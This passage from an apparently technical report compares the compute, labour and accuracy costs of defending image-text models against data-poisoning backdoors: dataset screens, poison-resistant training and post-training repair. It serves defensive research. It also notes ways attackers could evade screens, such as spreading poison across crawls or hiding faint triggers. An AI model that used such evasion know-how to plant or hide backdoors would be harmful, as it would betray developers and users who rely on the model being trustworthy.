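GPU prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour, a round number chosen for illustration. At $4, every cost would double.

| Screen of 5 billion pairs | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 1,200 | $2,400 |
| DAO, scoring only | 2,200 | $4,400 |
| DAO, scoring model trained on 12.8 billion samples | 20,800 | $42,000 |
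| DAO, scoring model trained for 30 passes | 219,000 | $440,000 |
| TraceGuard, if timed on one chip | 27,000 to 33,000 | $54,000 to $66,000 |
| TraceGuard, if timed on six chips | 160,000 to 200,000 | $320,000 to $400,000 |

Coles and colleagues needed more than 6 million GPU-hours to train the largest Apertus model, which would cost over $12 million at the same rate. The most expensive screen in the table would add less than 4% to that. But a small CLIP model costs much less to train, and the longer DAO screen could cost as much as the training.

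The same calculation works for text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.2 million H100-hours at 40% of top speed. That costs about $8.3 million at $2 an hour. Running the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier over the same text takes about 5,600 hours and costs $11,000, while a 7-billion-parameter model would take 97,000 hours and cost $190,000. These figures exclude preparing and moving the data, which seems to have taken much of the time in Deep Ignorance.

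A screen can also save money by preventing a failed training run. Suppose a developer had to repeat a $12 million run after discovering a backdoor. A $440,000 screen would pay for itself if it had at least a 3.7% chance of preventing the repeat, and a $42,000 screen would need only a 0.35% chance. This calculation leaves out the harm a backdoor could do before anyone discovered it. It also assumes that the screen would stop the attack, which is the most doubtful part.

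### Human work

Having people check everything a screen removes would cost far more than running the screen. If a screen wrongly removed 5% of 5 billion pairs, checking those 250 million pairs at five seconds each would take about 347,000 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the checking would cost $6.9 million, almost 16 times as much as the most expensive screen in the table.

A developer doesn't need to do this, because the screen can remove pairs without a person's approval. Reviewers could instead check a sample to see what kinds of data the screen is removing. Checking 1,000 removed pairs from each of 100 sources would take about 139 hours and cost $2,800. This would show whether any source was losing an unusual amount of useful data, but it would be unlikely to find any poison.

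If three engineers spent six months building and testing the screen, at an assumed $400,000 a year each, their labour would cost $600,000, which is more than the computing cost of any screen in the table. They would also have to plant test attacks, train trial models and decide how much data to remove. Most of this work would take about as long for 5 billion pairs as for 50 million, so labour would take up a larger share of a small developer's training budget.

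### Lost data and storage

The average web image is cheap to replace. At the LAION-400M estimate of $5,000 per billion image-text pairs, replacing 250 million would cost about $1,250. The replacements would need screening too, but the total cost would still be small as long as the web had enough similar images.

Removing data can save compute. If a screen removes 5% of the pairs and the developer keeps the same number of passes, training takes 5% less compute. This saving exceeds the 2.3% needed to screen every sample with a 7-billion-parameter model. To keep the original training length, the developer could instead repeat the remaining data slightly more often.

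The real loss depends on which data the screen removes. On clean CC3M data, Li and colleagues found that TraceGuard removed 5% of all pairs but 43% of those that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three of its six features. Some of these were probably pairs with bad captions, whose removal does little harm. Others may have had unusual images that are hard to replace because the web contains few like them. Li and colleagues also warn that uneven removal can change the make-up of a dataset, and that having data removed does not prove that a contributor meant harm.

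Testing accuracy on a single dataset can also miss losses on others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on data screened by CASCADE lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points compared with training on clean data. On six other datasets, the model averaged 66.1%, while standard CLIP averaged 72.0%. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 75.6% to 64.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for robustness. However, they don't compare the model with one that had the same further training on unscreened CC3M data, so the further training itself may have caused some of the drop.

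Storage adds less to the cost. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, 10 terabytes of embeddings would cost $200 a month. If the images averaged 50 kilobytes, all 5 billion would fill 250 terabytes and cost $5,000 a month. A developer needs the images for training anyway, but may have to keep them longer to screen them again. Downloading them again would save on storage, but an attacker could have swapped some of them in the meantime.

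### Repeating the screen

A developer who regularly adds new data has to pay some of these costs again. If each new crawl adds 500 million pairs to the original 5 billion, computing the new embeddings takes only a tenth as long as it did the first time. Other steps are harder to reuse:

- DAO's scoring model hasn't learned any triggers that appear only in the new data, so it needs more training.
- TraceGuard ranks each sample against the whole dataset, so its later stages have to run again. In the largest timed test, these stages took more than half of the total time.
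- CASCADE can't be applied directly to a dataset that keeps growing, according to Chen and colleagues.

Screening each new crawl separately would be cheaper, but an attacker could spread the poisoned pairs over several crawls so that no single crawl contained a visible pattern. To guard against this, the developer could screen each new crawl on its own and the full dataset less often, for example before each major training run.

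A developer also has reason to screen old data again when someone discovers a new attack. If the new detector uses the same encoder, the developer can reuse the stored embeddings and skip the first stage. Otherwise, it has to process every image again. Running five encoders to guard against the weaknesses of any single one would multiply the cost of the first stage by about five.

### Training that resists poison

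A developer can change the training procedure so that poisoned samples do less harm, instead of removing them. During training, RoCLIP finds similar samples for each image and changes the pairing of images and captions, which weakens the link between a poisoned image and its false caption. SafeCLIP first sorts the data into safe and risky pairs. It matches images with captions only for the safe pairs, and trains on the images and captions of the risky pairs separately.

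These methods took much longer than a screen in the only direct comparison of run times. Chen and colleagues report that screening with CASCADE added 12 minutes to CLIP training on four RTX 4090s. Training with RoCLIP took nearly 14 hours in total, and training with SafeCLIP took more than 41, largely because SafeCLIP creates altered copies of about three quarters of the data. These timings support *BadCLIP++*'s description of SafeCLIP as too computationally demanding to be practical.

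The gap in compute between robust training and screening would probably widen for larger models. A scoring model's share of the compute falls as the victim model grows, but the overhead of robust training grows with the victim model. If a method adds 50% to the compute for each training step, it adds 50% to the whole training run, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion. The developer also has to repeat this extra computation for every new model, but can reuse a screened dataset.

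Robust training did worse than screening in published tests, so it doesn't seem to justify the extra compute. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on poisoned copies of CC3M. The table gives averages for eight of their nine attacks, leaving out the wave pattern.

| Training method | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no screen | 16.7% | 86.0% |
| RoCLIP, no screen | 12.9% | 24.4% |
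| SafeCLIP, no screen | 17.1% | 37.6% |
| Ordinary training after DAO removes 10% | 16.4% | 3.3% |

RoCLIP reduced the model's accuracy by almost a quarter. SafeCLIP preserved accuracy, but several attacks still worked more than half the time, and neither method stopped targeted poisoning. Huang and colleagues chose DAO for their defence, so they had a reason to tune it carefully. They point out that developers can use both screening and robust training, since robust training also works on screened data.

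### Repairing the finished model

A third option is to train the model as usual and remove any backdoor afterwards. Bansal and colleagues do this with CleanCLIP, which continues training on clean image-caption pairs. As well as matching images with captions, the model learns to match each image with an altered copy of itself and each caption with a slightly reworded version. Because these extra tasks treat images and text separately, they weaken the association between the trigger and the attacker's caption.

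Repair takes little compute because it uses little data. Bansal and colleagues trained their models on CC3M for 64 passes, then repaired them with 10 passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The repair used about 0.5% as many samples as the original training, or roughly 1% of the compute once the altered copies are included. If 100,000 pairs were also enough for a model trained on 12.8 billion samples, repair would take less than 0.02% of the compute. CleanCLIP also reduced the effect of a backdoor in a model trained on 400 million pairs, but they had planted this backdoor afterwards by training the model further. A backdoor present from the start might be harder to remove.

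The repair depends on clean data. When Bansal and colleagues used the same extra tasks while training on poisoned data, the three attacks that replaced captions still worked on 88% to 99% of test images. They took the pairs for the repair from a copy of CC3M that they assumed was free of poison, but the birthday cake pictures in that dataset show that this assumption is risky. A person could check 100,000 pairs in about 139 hours, but might not notice a faint trigger or one hidden in a correctly captioned photograph.

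InverTune, another repair method, reconstructs the likely trigger from the finished model and then retrains selected parts of the model to ignore it. CleanerCLIP continues training on captions with slightly altered meanings. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with RoCLIP and two screens on the same nine attacks. The figures are averages and come from the team that designed CASCADE.

| Method | When it acts | Accuracy | ASR | ASR for BadCLIP |
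|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 58.9% | 80.4% | 98.9% |
| RoCLIP | During training | 45.1% | 7.3% | 47.2% |
| CleanCLIP | After training | 54.3% | 19.7% | 89.6% |
| CleanerCLIP | After training | 52.7% | 6.5% | 17.9% |
| InverTune | After training | 55.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DAO | Before training | 56.1% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| CASCADE | Before training | 58.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

CleanCLIP takes little compute but is almost useless against BadCLIP, whose trigger is already tuned to fit the attacker's caption. InverTune, the strongest alternative to screening, stopped the attacks nearly as well as CASCADE but left accuracy about two percentage points lower. The comparison may favour CASCADE, because its designers ran all the other methods themselves. However, they used the published code, and their results for RoCLIP agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that the method reduces accuracy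 by about a quarter.

Repair makes the most sense for a developer who already has a trained model, or who downloaded one and has no access to its training data. A developer training a new model could screen the data and then repair the model as a precaution. Doing both with CASCADE and CleanCLIP would probably add only a few per cent to the compute. But each repair in the table lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points, and the developer would lose that accuracy even if the data had never been poisoned.
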